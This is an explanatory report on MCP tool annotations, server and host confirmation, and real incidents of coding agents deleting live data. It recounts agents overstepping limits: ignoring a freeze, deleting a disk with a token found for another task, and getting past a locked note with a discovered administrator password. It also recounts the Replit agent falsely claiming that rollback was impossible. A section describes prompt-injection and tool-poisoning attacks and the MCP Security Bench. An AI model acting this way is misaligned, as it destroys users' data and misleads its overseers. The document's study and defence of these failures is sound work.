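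The author may not have meant any harm. The tool may have been read-only when the author annotated it, and someone may have added the clean-up routine a year later. Labelling a harmless tool as destructive only makes the user answer an unnecessary question. An error is unsafe when it removes a check, and `readOnlyHint: true` is the label most likely to do that.

If that label came from an unknown server, a host that followed the specification would ignore it and use the defaults, under which `list_notes` and `delete_note` look the same. So the annotations can distinguish reading from deleting only on servers the host already has some reason to trust.

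### A label for a tool that can do anything

Even a completely honest author has trouble labelling a general tool. A tool called `run_sql` might pass any command to a database in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases. These are four possible arguments:

```sql
SELECT title FROM notes;
INSERT INTO notes (title) VALUES ('Shopping, May');
DELETE FROM notes WHERE id = 'n17';
DELETE FROM notes;
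```

The four commands read the titles, add a note, erase one note and erase every note. But the server sends the tool's annotations before any of these commands exists, so the same annotations have to cover all four. The careful choice is to describe the worst case, with `readOnlyHint` false and `destructiveHint` true. A host that acts on these annotations will then warn the user about the `SELECT` command just as it warns about deleting everything. The specification's tools page uses such a tool, `execute_sql`, to illustrate another feature, and gives it no annotations.

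*SEP-1862*, posted by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), describes the same difficulty with a tool called `manage_files`. The tool's developer must declare it destructive even though some of its actions only read, so users see needless confirmation requests, and models may avoid the tool because of its label.

Morrow proposed a new request, `tools/resolve`, that a client would send before calling a tool. The client would give the tool's name and the intended arguments, and the server would return the tool's definition with annotations for that use. For `manage_files` with the action `read`, the server would set `readOnlyHint` to true. A client could skip the request if it was not going to ask the user for confirmation anyway, and the ordinary annotations would still describe the tool's worst case.

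This would work well for a tool with a short list of named actions. It would be harder for `run_sql`, because the server would need to work out what a command does without running it. In many databases, even a `SELECT` can call a stored function that deletes rows. The refined label would come from the same server as the original, so the client would have to trust that server just as much. Connor Peet of Microsoft supported the idea but asked what a client should do if the returned definition listed different arguments from the ones the client had just sent.

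Developers can avoid much of the problem today by offering two tools. `query_sql` could use a read-only database account, and `change_sql` could use one that can write. The database would then refuse a deletion sent through `query_sql`, so the tool's read-only label would be true even if the model wrote the wrong command.

### How many tools carry annotations

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the annotations on remote servers. They copied the official registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a tool list from all 9,234 servers that offered a remote address, without supplying credentials or calling any tools. Just over half of the servers (4,838) listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Of the rest, 4,318 failed to connect, 74 timed out and four returned an empty list.

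Of all the tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four annotation fields and 61.7% had all four. These shares are high largely because of one publisher, Pipeworx, which ran 1,274 of the servers and supplied 44,227 tools (45.0% of the total), all of which had all four fields. Among the other 54,064 tools, 52.8% had at least one field and 30.3% had all four.

The same publisher, Pipeworx, also affected which values the annotations contained. The most common set of values described a tool as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. It covered 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when Pipeworx was excluded. These figures imply that about four-fifths of Pipeworx's tools carried identical labels. The labels may all be accurate, since a company can easily publish thousands of tools that look things up. But a field filled in by a template doesn't show that anybody considered the individual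 tool, and Trofimov and Novikov decline to infer what authors intended.

Tool authors had set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of all tools. In most cases it had no meaning, because 52.8% of all tools combined it with `readOnlyHint: true`. (The match with the percentage above is a coincidence.) The hint applied to the remaining 12.9% of tools. Authors declared only 3.1% of all tools, or about 3,000, destructive, and declared that the other 9.8% write but only add things. Without Pipeworx, the results are similar: the hint applied to 11.7% of tools, and 3.2% were declared destructive.

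The 3.1% counts only tools that were declared destructive, so it doesn't estimate how many tools can destroy data. Another 26.0% of tools had no annotations, and the defaults class those as potentially destructive too. For each tool declared destructive, a host should therefore treat more than eight others the same way only because nobody had annotated them. Excluding Pipeworx, the ratio was nearly 15 to one.

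The best figures for local servers come from Afsar, whose test program tried to start each package in the random sample described earlier and recorded the tools' annotations. Of the 2,766 tools on the servers that started, 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. In the hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so a study of well-known servers would make annotations look more common than they are.

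| | Remote servers | Remote servers without Pipeworx | Local servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Trofimov and Novikov | Trofimov and Novikov | Afsar |
| Servers that returned tools | 4,838 | 3,564 | 194 |
| Tools | 98,291 | 54,064 | 2,766 |
| Tools without annotations | 26.0% | 47.2% | 58.8% |
| Tools declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% | not reported |

The last two columns suggest that remote servers are somewhat better annotated, but the studies chose and tested servers differently. Trofimov and Novikov tried every remote server in the registry. Afsar sampled packages from a single JavaScript catalogue about four weeks later and ran them on one machine.

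Afsar's percentage is also less precise than a sample of 2,766 tools would suggest. Of the 194 servers with tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so the sample effectively contains 194 decisions. The largest server had 300 tools, and if its author had decided the other way, the overall rate would have changed by nearly 11 percentage points. The absence of partly annotated servers is firmer evidence. If a share *p* of servers were partly annotated, the chance of seeing none in 194 draws would be (1 − *p*)¹⁹⁴, which falls to 5% at *p* = 1.53%. Afsar gives 1.53% as an upper bound, but also mentions an earlier, unreleased run that found four such servers among 214.

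Neither study could examine tools that require a login. Trofimov and Novikov did not classify their 4,318 failed connections, but the many login requirements that Wang and colleagues encountered in October suggest that some of these servers required one. Servers that handle mail or payments normally require a login, so both studies probably missed many of the tools that can do the most damage.

Developers also had a poor example to copy. "Everything", an official server that demonstrates MCP's features, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026. *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) then added all four fields to every tool so that the server could act as a complete reference.

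### Proposals for new annotations

The maintainers' March post describes several uses for the existing fields, most commonly deciding when to ask for confirmation. A company can also give more weight to annotations from its own servers than to those from unknown servers, or use annotations in a policy engine, a program that applies rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". Much of this was still only a possibility at the time of the post. No MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations, and the closest equivalent in wide use was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

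The post also says that annotations do not help a model resist planted instructions and cannot stop a server from lying. Each annotation describes only one tool, so annotations do not cover the risky combinations discussed earlier. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": an agent that can read private data, sees untrusted content and can communicate with the outside gives an attacker everything needed to steal data.

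Many of the proposed additions try to describe these combinations. The March post and the April charter of an interest group on annotations list seven relevant Specification Enhancement Proposals between them:

| Proposal | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1487 | `trustedHint` |
| 1560 | `secretHint` |
| 1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` |
| 1862 | annotations that depend on a call's arguments (`tools/resolve`) |
| 1913 | trust and sensitivity of data |
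| 1984 | a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces |
| 2417 | model preferences for tools |

Proposal 1913, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would attach labels to requests and results as well as to tools. If a tool returned private data, the label would stay with that data for the rest of the session, and a host could block tools that send information elsewhere. An experimental implementation by kapil8811, a contributor from Microsoft, includes a demonstration server for a clinic (*added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*). It has a field for the severity of a call's outcome, which could distinguish erasing one note from erasing a database. The other fields deal mainly with data leaks. Most of the seven proposals would do little to prevent a mistaken deletion.

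Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* sets out the interest group's work. Morrow and Reichel lead the group, which includes members from Microsoft, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. The group is considering whether annotations should be able to change between calls, whether results should carry them, and whether a few simple hints are better than a rich vocabulary. It can only make recommendations. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, it would have to start a working group to sponsor a proposal, and more than half of the Core Maintainers would then have to vote in favour.

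So far, the maintainers have adopted none of the seven proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes in the July revision, none of which adds or alters an annotation. The protocol's index of proposals, which has entries up to October 2026, lists none of the seven as accepted or final.

There is no sign of a formal rejection either. Proposal 1862 gained a sponsor in February 2026 and became a draft, but the sponsor was later inactive on it for 18 days, according to an automated message. A proposal can stall without anyone deciding that it is a bad idea, because it becomes dormant after 180 days without a sponsor. Its author can revive it by finding one.

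### A vocabulary or a false assurance

The best argument for annotations is that they give programs a common way to describe risk and take developers almost no effort to add. A company that runs 50 servers of its own and requires its developers to annotate every tool could write one rule about destructive tools instead of keeping a list of several hundred names. An occasional wrong annotation is tolerable if the rule also uses other evidence, such as the permissions of the account that the server uses. Descriptions in English are no more trustworthy than annotations and are harder for a program to interpret.

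Under the test in the maintainers' March post, a new annotation is a contract rather than a hint if its value depends on being true, and it then belongs in a layer that can enforce it. Yet the post's example of how a client might use `readOnlyHint: true` is skipping the confirmation dialogue, which is safe only if the label is true. Critics can point out that, by the maintainers' own test, the field is a contract whenever a host uses it to skip confirmation, and nothing in MCP enforces it. The other fields also leave gaps. For example, `idempotentHint` doesn't tell a host how to find out whether a call took effect after its reply was lost.

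How serious this is depends on how often the labels are wrong, and neither study measured that. Trofimov and Novikov recorded what servers declared but called no tools, and Afsar called none with side effects. The census contained at least 51,900 tools with a read-only label. If 1% of those labels were false, about 520 tools could change something without a host asking first. The true rate may be much lower, particularly among tools that only look up public information.

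Researchers could estimate it by running a random sample of these tools on test accounts and comparing the stored data before and after each call. Until then, a host's developer can safely add a warning to any tool labelled "destructive", whoever wrote the label, but should remove a warning from a tool labelled "read-only" only with separate evidence that the label is true, such as the tool using a database account that cannot write.

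## Why agents make destructive calls that nobody wanted

A tool can do exactly what its label says and still be the wrong one to call. A model chooses each call based on text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. An order such as "change nothing until Monday" is only part of that text, so it makes a deletion less likely but doesn't block one that the model requests anyway. A read-only database account, like the one suggested for `query_sql`, is a firmer safeguard.

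Unwanted writes happen in four main ways. A model may misread the task, act on the wrong target, get around an obstacle with access that nobody meant it to use, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted. Accidents often combine two of these.

### Four routes to an unwanted write

Suppose the user of the notes server asks which shopping lists are out of date. The user wants an answer, but the model treats the question as a request to tidy up:

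```
list_notes()          → n17 "Shopping, March"; n18 "Shopping, April"
delete_note("n17")    → "Deleted note n17."
```

Railway, a company that hosts websites and databases, has its own AI agent. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported asking the agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database and the disk that held its data, then set up an empty replacement. The disk had contained about 400 MB of backups. The customer later marked the thread as solved without saying whether the data was recovered.

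A model can also understand the task and carry it out in the wrong place. Here the user wants to empty a test notebook, and the model looks up its address in a settings file:

```
read_file("test-settings")             → notebook = "main"
delete_all_notes(notebook = "main")    → "Deleted 212 notes."
```

The settings file is wrong, and "main" is the notebook the user works in every day. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, something very similar happened to the software engineer Bruno Lemos in July 2026. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol for made-up data for local tests. The model ran the project's tests and then started a clean-up that emptied the users table of the live database, because the project's settings gave the live database's address as the test address. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding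 safeguards.

An agent can make the same mistake with files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment containing junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. The agent treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. A person asked to approve either clean-up might well have agreed, because the command named a test database or a test folder and the error was in what that name pointed to.

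Other unwanted writes begin with an obstacle. In the next example the user asks the agent to add milk to the April list, but somebody has locked the note:

```
edit_note("n18", add "milk")            → error: this note is locked
search_files("notes password")          → administrator's password in an old script
delete_note("n18", as administrator)    → "Deleted note n18."
create_note("Shopping, April", "milk")  → "Created note n31."
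```

The April list now has milk on it, but the rest of the list is gone, and the user never offered the administrator's password. *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a comparable accident with the coding tool Antigravity and the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user trying to fix an administrator's access to an app found the whole database empty. According to the model's explanation, it had deleted all the tables while trying to reset the administrator's password.

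Finally, the instruction may come from somebody else. The user asks for a summary of a web page saved as a note:

```
read_note("n22")      → text of the page, including an instruction to the model
delete_note("n17")    → "Deleted note n17."
```

Whoever wrote the page has used the reader's own agent to delete the reader's note.

Accidents have probably caused more damage than attacks so far. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) documents 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents from GitHub issue trackers, and the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks. Developers use issue trackers to report bugs, so these records may miss successful attacks. But the incidents with the fullest public records also involved no attacker.

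### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business-software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of a report by The Register, describes what happened day by day.

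The app used one database for development and live data, although Lemkin had assumed they were separate. By 18 July he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr, some database queries came back empty, and the agent then ran destructive commands on the live data. It erased 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent also told Lemkin that it could not roll the database back and had destroyed every earlier version. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that a rollback includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could still recover.

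Both sides agree on the central facts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) and wrote that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The cause is less certain, because the story that the agent "panicked" at the empty results comes from its own answers to Lemkin's questions. When a user asks a model why it did something, the model generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, not from a record of what produced the call. This agent had also just been wrong about the rollback. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, recommends distrusting agents' self-reports.

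Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this", but neither SaaStr's account nor The Register's shows that he gave eleven warnings against deleting the database. SaaStr's account connects the warnings with changes to code during the freeze. The Register quotes the remark just after describing a different problem, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

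The agent could write to the live database because the app had no other database. None of these accounts mentions MCP, and the agent worked inside Replit's own platform, so the case shows a risk of agents with write access in general. Replit has since separated development databases from live ones. According to Replit, its agent can edit the development database, and publishing the app applies changes in that database's structure, including deleted columns and tables, to the live one. An agent's mistake could therefore still reach live data if the user publishes without noticing it.

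### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of its database to 24 April 2026, a Friday. The founder's account, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, followed about 30 hours later. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a rehearsal copy of the company's system. In outline, it took these steps:

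```
routine task in staging          → error: credentials do not match
search for a Railway token       → a token stored for another purpose
volumeDelete(volume ID, token)   → disk deleted, along with its backups
```

A token is a string of characters that works like a password for software. PocketOS had created this one to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete disks. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored each disk's backups with the disk, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

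Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. The article's author had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation also came after the fact, but it fits the request, which contained the disk's identifier and did not name an environment. If it is right, the agent both improvised a way around an obstacle and misjudged what the deletion would affect.

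The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive git commands that the user had not requested. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the rule did not mention deleting disks. Whoever writes such rules has to foresee each kind of damage, and the model may still ignore them. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are only advice and that the services an agent calls must enforce the limits.

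Crane wrote that customers could not restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. But Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's public response, lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Narrower tokens therefore existed, but PocketOS needed one limited to particular operations, such as one that could manage domains but not delete disks, and Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token of that kind.

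People could make the same mistake without an agent. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used the same `volumeDelete` request to remove one of two conflicting disks and had deleted the one with the live data. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the request deletes a disk immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through the company's website. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended that period to requests sent by software.

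The agent made this call without MCP, by sending an ordinary web request straight to Railway, as any agent with a command line and a powerful token could have done. Railway also runs an MCP server, and Crane advised customers to reconsider connecting it to live systems, because the server used the same permissions. Abdelwahab presents the server as the safer option because the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools, so that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

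That claim is too strong. A fixed set of tools prevents calls outside the set, but an agent can still pick the wrong tool or give the right tool the wrong identifier. The MCP server also would not have restrained an agent that could still run commands and read the file containing the token.

### A live database used as scratch space, July 2026

Three months later, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post for a Russian security news site in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent was using Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases. Prisma's `prisma migrate diff` command compares two versions of a database's structure. It can use a shadow database, a scratch database where Prisma replays earlier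 changes.

The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild its tables from an outdated list of changes. According to Prisma, the program wipes the shadow database without asking at the start of every run because the contents are supposed to be disposable. The documentation warns users not to give the same address for both databases.

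All 22 tables were affected. The developer lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated list did not include them. A few minutes later the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other copies but had to rebuild part of the site.

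The only source for the session is one developer's post, but the mechanism is well documented. Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the next major version of Prisma has no shadow database, which removes this hazard for people as well as agents.

The agent ran a Prisma command without using MCP, so this is again a risk of write access in general. But if `migrate_diff` were an MCP tool, it would be as hard to label as `run_sql`. Its author might call it read-only in good faith, since a comparison normally changes nothing of value. To catch the mistake, a person approving the call would have to notice that one address was wrong.

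### Prompt injection and tool poisoning

In prompt injection, an attacker tries to cause damage by planting instructions in something the agent may read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the fetched material together as text. A host can mark which part came from outside, but the model still has to interpret the mark correctly. The attacker does not need a password, because the agent already has the user's access.

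*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of agent failures and exploits, includes a June 2025 case in which researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. The user did not have to click on anything in the message. Copilot retrieved the email while working on the user's request.

Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection in which the attacker hides the instruction in a tool's description. MCP gives attackers a convenient way to do this, because hosts routinely put descriptions written by outsiders into the model's input. Suppose a user connects a weather server to the same chat application as the notes server:

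```
tools/list, weather server         → get_forecast, with a hidden instruction
                                     in its description
delete_note("n17"), notes server   → "Deleted note n17."
```

The model never called `get_forecast`. Neither server receives the other's messages, but both supply text to the same model, so a description from one can influence calls to the other. Reviewing the notes server would not reveal the problem.

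*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such attacks worked on the models of that year. It used 2,000 attack attempts built from 65 realistic tasks in ten subject areas, with 405 tools. The test program ran the tools over MCP instead of simulating their replies. The benchmark assumes an attacker who controls a malicious server and can plant text in outside material, but cannot alter the model or the user's request.

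The benchmark's twelve attack types, some of which combine methods, cover each stage of a tool call. Before the call, an attacker can give a malicious tool a name that imitates another tool's, advertise it as the best choice or put an instruction in its description. The tool may then request an unnecessary argument to obtain information. After the call, its reply may be disguised as a user message, report a false error with instructions for "fixing" it, or direct the model to another, harmful tool. An attacker can also plant instructions in material that a legitimate tool retrieves.

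Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates as high as 75.83%. They tested nine or ten models (the paper gives both numbers) and found that stronger models were more vulnerable, which they attribute to greater skill at calling tools and following instructions. Many of the attacks require the model to find a particular tool and call it correctly, so a model may resist them only because it uses tools poorly. The benchmark therefore also includes a score that combines resistance to attacks with performance on the user's task.

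These figures are out of date, because newer models have replaced the ones in the test. Even in 2025, they did not measure how often users were attacked, because all 2,000 attempts contained an attack. Kraishan's scan of the registry, described earlier, found no overtly malicious instructions in tool descriptions, so most users may rarely encounter a poisoned tool. Not every successful attack destroyed something, either. In one example, the malicious tool only obtains the name of the model that the agent uses.

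### Why the cases do not give a rate

It would be useful to know how many of an agent's writes end in an unwanted deletion, but the published cases cannot tell us. Let *W* be the number of writes that agents make, *r* the share of them that destroy something nobody wanted destroyed, and *p* the share of those accidents that become public. The number of public cases is then

*C* = *W* × *r* × *p*.

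Researchers can count *C*. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) collected more than 7,200 public reports of security incidents involving AI. Cyera, the security company that published the study, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Those 188 cases are consistent with very different accident rates, depending on what share of accidents became public. Suppose, for illustration, that agents made 10 billion writes in the period and that all 188 cases were unwanted destruction. If one accident in ten became public, there were 1,880 accidents, or about one per 5.3 million writes. If only one in 10,000 became public, there were 1.88 million, or about one per 5,300 writes.

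Comparisons between models have the same problem. Claude models appear in the PocketOS and Prisma cases, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* names Claude Code as the agent that allegedly followed the Windows links. But Claude Code was the most common host in PostHog's figures, and a widely used program will appear in more accident reports even if it is no more dangerous than others. An increase in reports over time may come from more use, more publicity or more accidents.

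Accidents also get uneven publicity. Lemkin and Crane both run companies and wrote about their losses on social media, and each could quote an agent's apology. A company that quietly restores a table from last night's backup has little reason to tell anyone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Of those with a known outcome, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover. The share among all accidents is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a permanent loss.

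Unnoticed accidents distort the figures in the other direction, because users can't report a damaged file they don't know about. Where *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* could establish what users knew, 83% had noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed accidents could be much larger.

The apparent causes of failure depend partly on where the records come from. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) compared 397 failure records from research papers with 1,196 from GitHub. The papers emphasised planning and reasoning, while the GitHub records were mostly about tools, infrastructure and carrying out actions. They caution that the difference may reflect what each source makes visible rather than how common each kind of failure is.

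Some reports are also wrong. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (May 2026), siriuswitje blamed Railway's agent for the loss of a database, but Railway's staff found the data still on its original disk and traced the fault to a service outage the day before. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes Lemkin's data loss as permanent, although he recovered the data. *The Agent Incident Registry* avoids one source of confusion by separating actual harm from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. It lists the Replit deletion as actual harm and the Copilot email as a demonstration.

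Better counts are possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, so the failures can be compared with the number of sessions. But a session may contain no writes or hundreds, and there is no public count of successful writes. The companies that run hosts and servers are in the best position to produce one. Majeed and colleagues found that most hosts already log some MCP activity, so a company could publish how many writes its users' agents made in a month, and how many the users tried to undo, without revealing what anybody deleted.

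## Who asks a person before the call runs

Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent to change nothing without permission, but no program enforced the order. An approval step enforces such an order by holding the call until a person decides. In MCP, the host and the server can each provide this step. The host can pause before forwarding a call and show the user the tool and its arguments. The server can pause after receiving the call and, through a mechanism MCP calls elicitation, send back a question for the host to show the user.

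The host's developer decides on the first check and the server's developer decides on the second, often without contacting each other. MCP has no field for the host to report that the user has already agreed.

### How a server asks

A host that can show a server's questions to the user declares `elicitation` among its features in every request. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two modes. In form mode, the host shows a short form with text fields, numbers, tick boxes or lists of choices. In URL mode, the host asks the user to open a web page, which keeps passwords and payment details out of the host. A server must not use a mode that the host has not declared.

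Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to clear out old test data, and the model picks a tool called `drop_database` with the argument `orders_test`. Dropping a database means deleting it with everything in it. A server that uses elicitation answers the call with a question:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_drop": {
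        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Permanently delete orders_test (41,200 rows)?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "default": false } },
            "required": ["confirm"] } } } },
    "requestState": "…" } }
```

This reply ends the first request, and the server has deleted nothing so far. The host shows the form, makes clear which server is asking, and sends the whole call again under a new number with the user's answer added:

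```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "drop_database",
    "arguments": { "name": "orders_test" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_drop": { "action": "accept",
                        "content": { "confirm": true } } },
    "requestState": "…",
    "_meta": { … } } }
```

*Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes this pattern, which the July 2026 revision introduced so that servers don't have to store anything between the two calls. The server puts any information it needs from the first call in `requestState`, a string that the host must return unchanged.

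The user's `action` can be `accept`, `decline` or `cancel`, where `cancel` means that the user closed the form without choosing. An example in the documentation of the Model Context Protocol library for TypeScript goes ahead only on `accept`. If the form has a tick box, the server also has to check that `confirm` is true, because a user who submits the form with the box empty still sends `accept`, with `confirm` set to false. A server's author can also weaken the confirmation by setting the box's default to true. The specification advises hosts to fill in defaults, so the user would find the box already ticked.

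The second call might also differ from the first. If the user approved deleting `orders_test` and the second call names `orders`, a server that does not compare them would accept the old approval for the wrong database. The specification advises servers to put a fingerprint of the original arguments in `requestState`, protect it against tampering and reject a call that does not match. It warns that this alone does not stop a program from using one approval twice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs is not the one the user approved.

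Even a careful server receives only the host's report of an answer. Nothing in the message proves that a person saw the form.

### One tool on different hosts

The most detailed study of how the two checks combine is by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They describe a database server in the official registry whose drop-database tool asks the user through elicitation, but goes ahead without asking if the host does not support it. This behaviour is fail-open. A fail-closed server would refuse. The outcome of the same call depends on the host as well as the server:

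| What the host does by default | Examples | Fail-open server | Fail-closed server |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompts, but does not relay elicitation | Gemini CLI, Zed | deletes after the user approves in the host | refuses, even though the user approved |
| relays elicitation, but does not prompt | Goose, Open WebUI | deletes after the user answers the server's question | the same |
| neither | Cline, LibreChat | deletes, and nobody has asked the user | refuses |
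| both | VS Code | deletes after the user approves twice | the same |

The third row is the dangerous case. The server's author wrote a confirmation and may well have tested it on a host that displays it, but the confirmation never runs on Cline or LibreChat.

The specification does not settle what the server should do in that case. Its elicitation page says that servers MUST handle cases where the client fails to process the request, but a server could satisfy this by either deleting or refusing. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) is more specific. If processing a request requires a feature that the client has not declared, the server MUST return an error with the code −32021 that names the missing feature. This gives server developers who regard confirmation as required a standard way to refuse. But no rule specifies when confirmation is required, so developers who consider it optional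 can let the deletion run and still conform.

Servers therefore handle confirmation differently. Yao and colleagues cite a server for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, whose confirmation rules let a call run by default when elicitation is unavailable. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", which is true of some clients.

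A server can also skip the question by accident. According to the TypeScript library's documentation, the function that older servers use to ask a question produces an error on a connection that uses the July 2026 revision. A server written to treat any error as a sign that the host cannot ask, and to continue anyway, would delete without asking even on a host that supports elicitation. A gateway between the client and the server must also report correctly whether the client supports elicitation. According to AWS's documentation, its gateway declares elicitation to a server only if the client behind it has done so, which is the safe design. A gateway that declared support on behalf of every client would lead servers to send questions that nobody sees.

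### How servers confirm destructive calls

Yao and colleagues sorted destructive tools into five tiers by what happens on the default path. They count a tool as destructive if at least one possible call to it would permanently erase or overwrite data, send a message, make a payment or run any command the caller supplies.

| Tier | Server-side confirmation | Estimated share of destructive tools (95% interval) |
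|---|---|---|
| T0 | none, and no destructive annotation | 70% (43–88) |
| T1 | none, but the tool has a destructive annotation | 20% (6.1–44) |
| T2 | an argument or token that the model can supply itself | 8.9% (4.4–16) |
| T3 | elicitation, but the tool runs anyway if the host cannot relay it (fail-open) | 0.2% |
| T4 | a person must answer, or the tool refuses (fail-closed) | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% interval 82–95) are in the first two tiers, which have no server-side confirmation. This interval is much narrower than the interval for either tier alone, because the data show fairly well how many destructive tools lack confirmation but not how many of those have an annotation.

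The researchers started from 17,554 public code repositories in the official registry, written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 with the most stars and drew 800 of the others at random. A program with fixed rules found 16,711 tools in these 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because a tool's name contained "delete" or its description said the action was permanent. The researchers set aside 100 tools used to develop the program and drew 366 for closer study. Two language models from different companies, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, labelled each tool separately by reading its code. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases and on its tier in 95%. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, settled the disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools.

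Because popular repositories had a higher chance of selection, each tool in the sample represents a different number of tools in the registry. That number is

*w* × *N* / *n*,

where *w* is the number of repositories that each sampled repository represents, *N* is the number of flagged tools in a group, and *n* is the number of those that the models labelled. For the 200 popular repositories *w* is 1, and for the rest it is 17,354 / 800 ≈ 21.7. In the less popular repositories, the program had provisionally placed 404 tools in T0, and the models labelled 71 of them. Each therefore represents 21.7 × 404 / 71 ≈ 123 tools. In the popular repositories, the same calculation gives 1 × 356 / 51 ≈ 7. The share of a tier is the total weight of its destructive tools divided by the total weight of all destructive tools.

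To check the labels, two people classified 60 tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models' tier for 58. They were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five, the models called an action destructive, such as renaming a project, but the people judged it reversible or harmless. The researchers also edited the confirmation code in copies of real servers and wrote 30 artificial ones, so they knew the right answers in advance. Both models assigned the correct tier every time.

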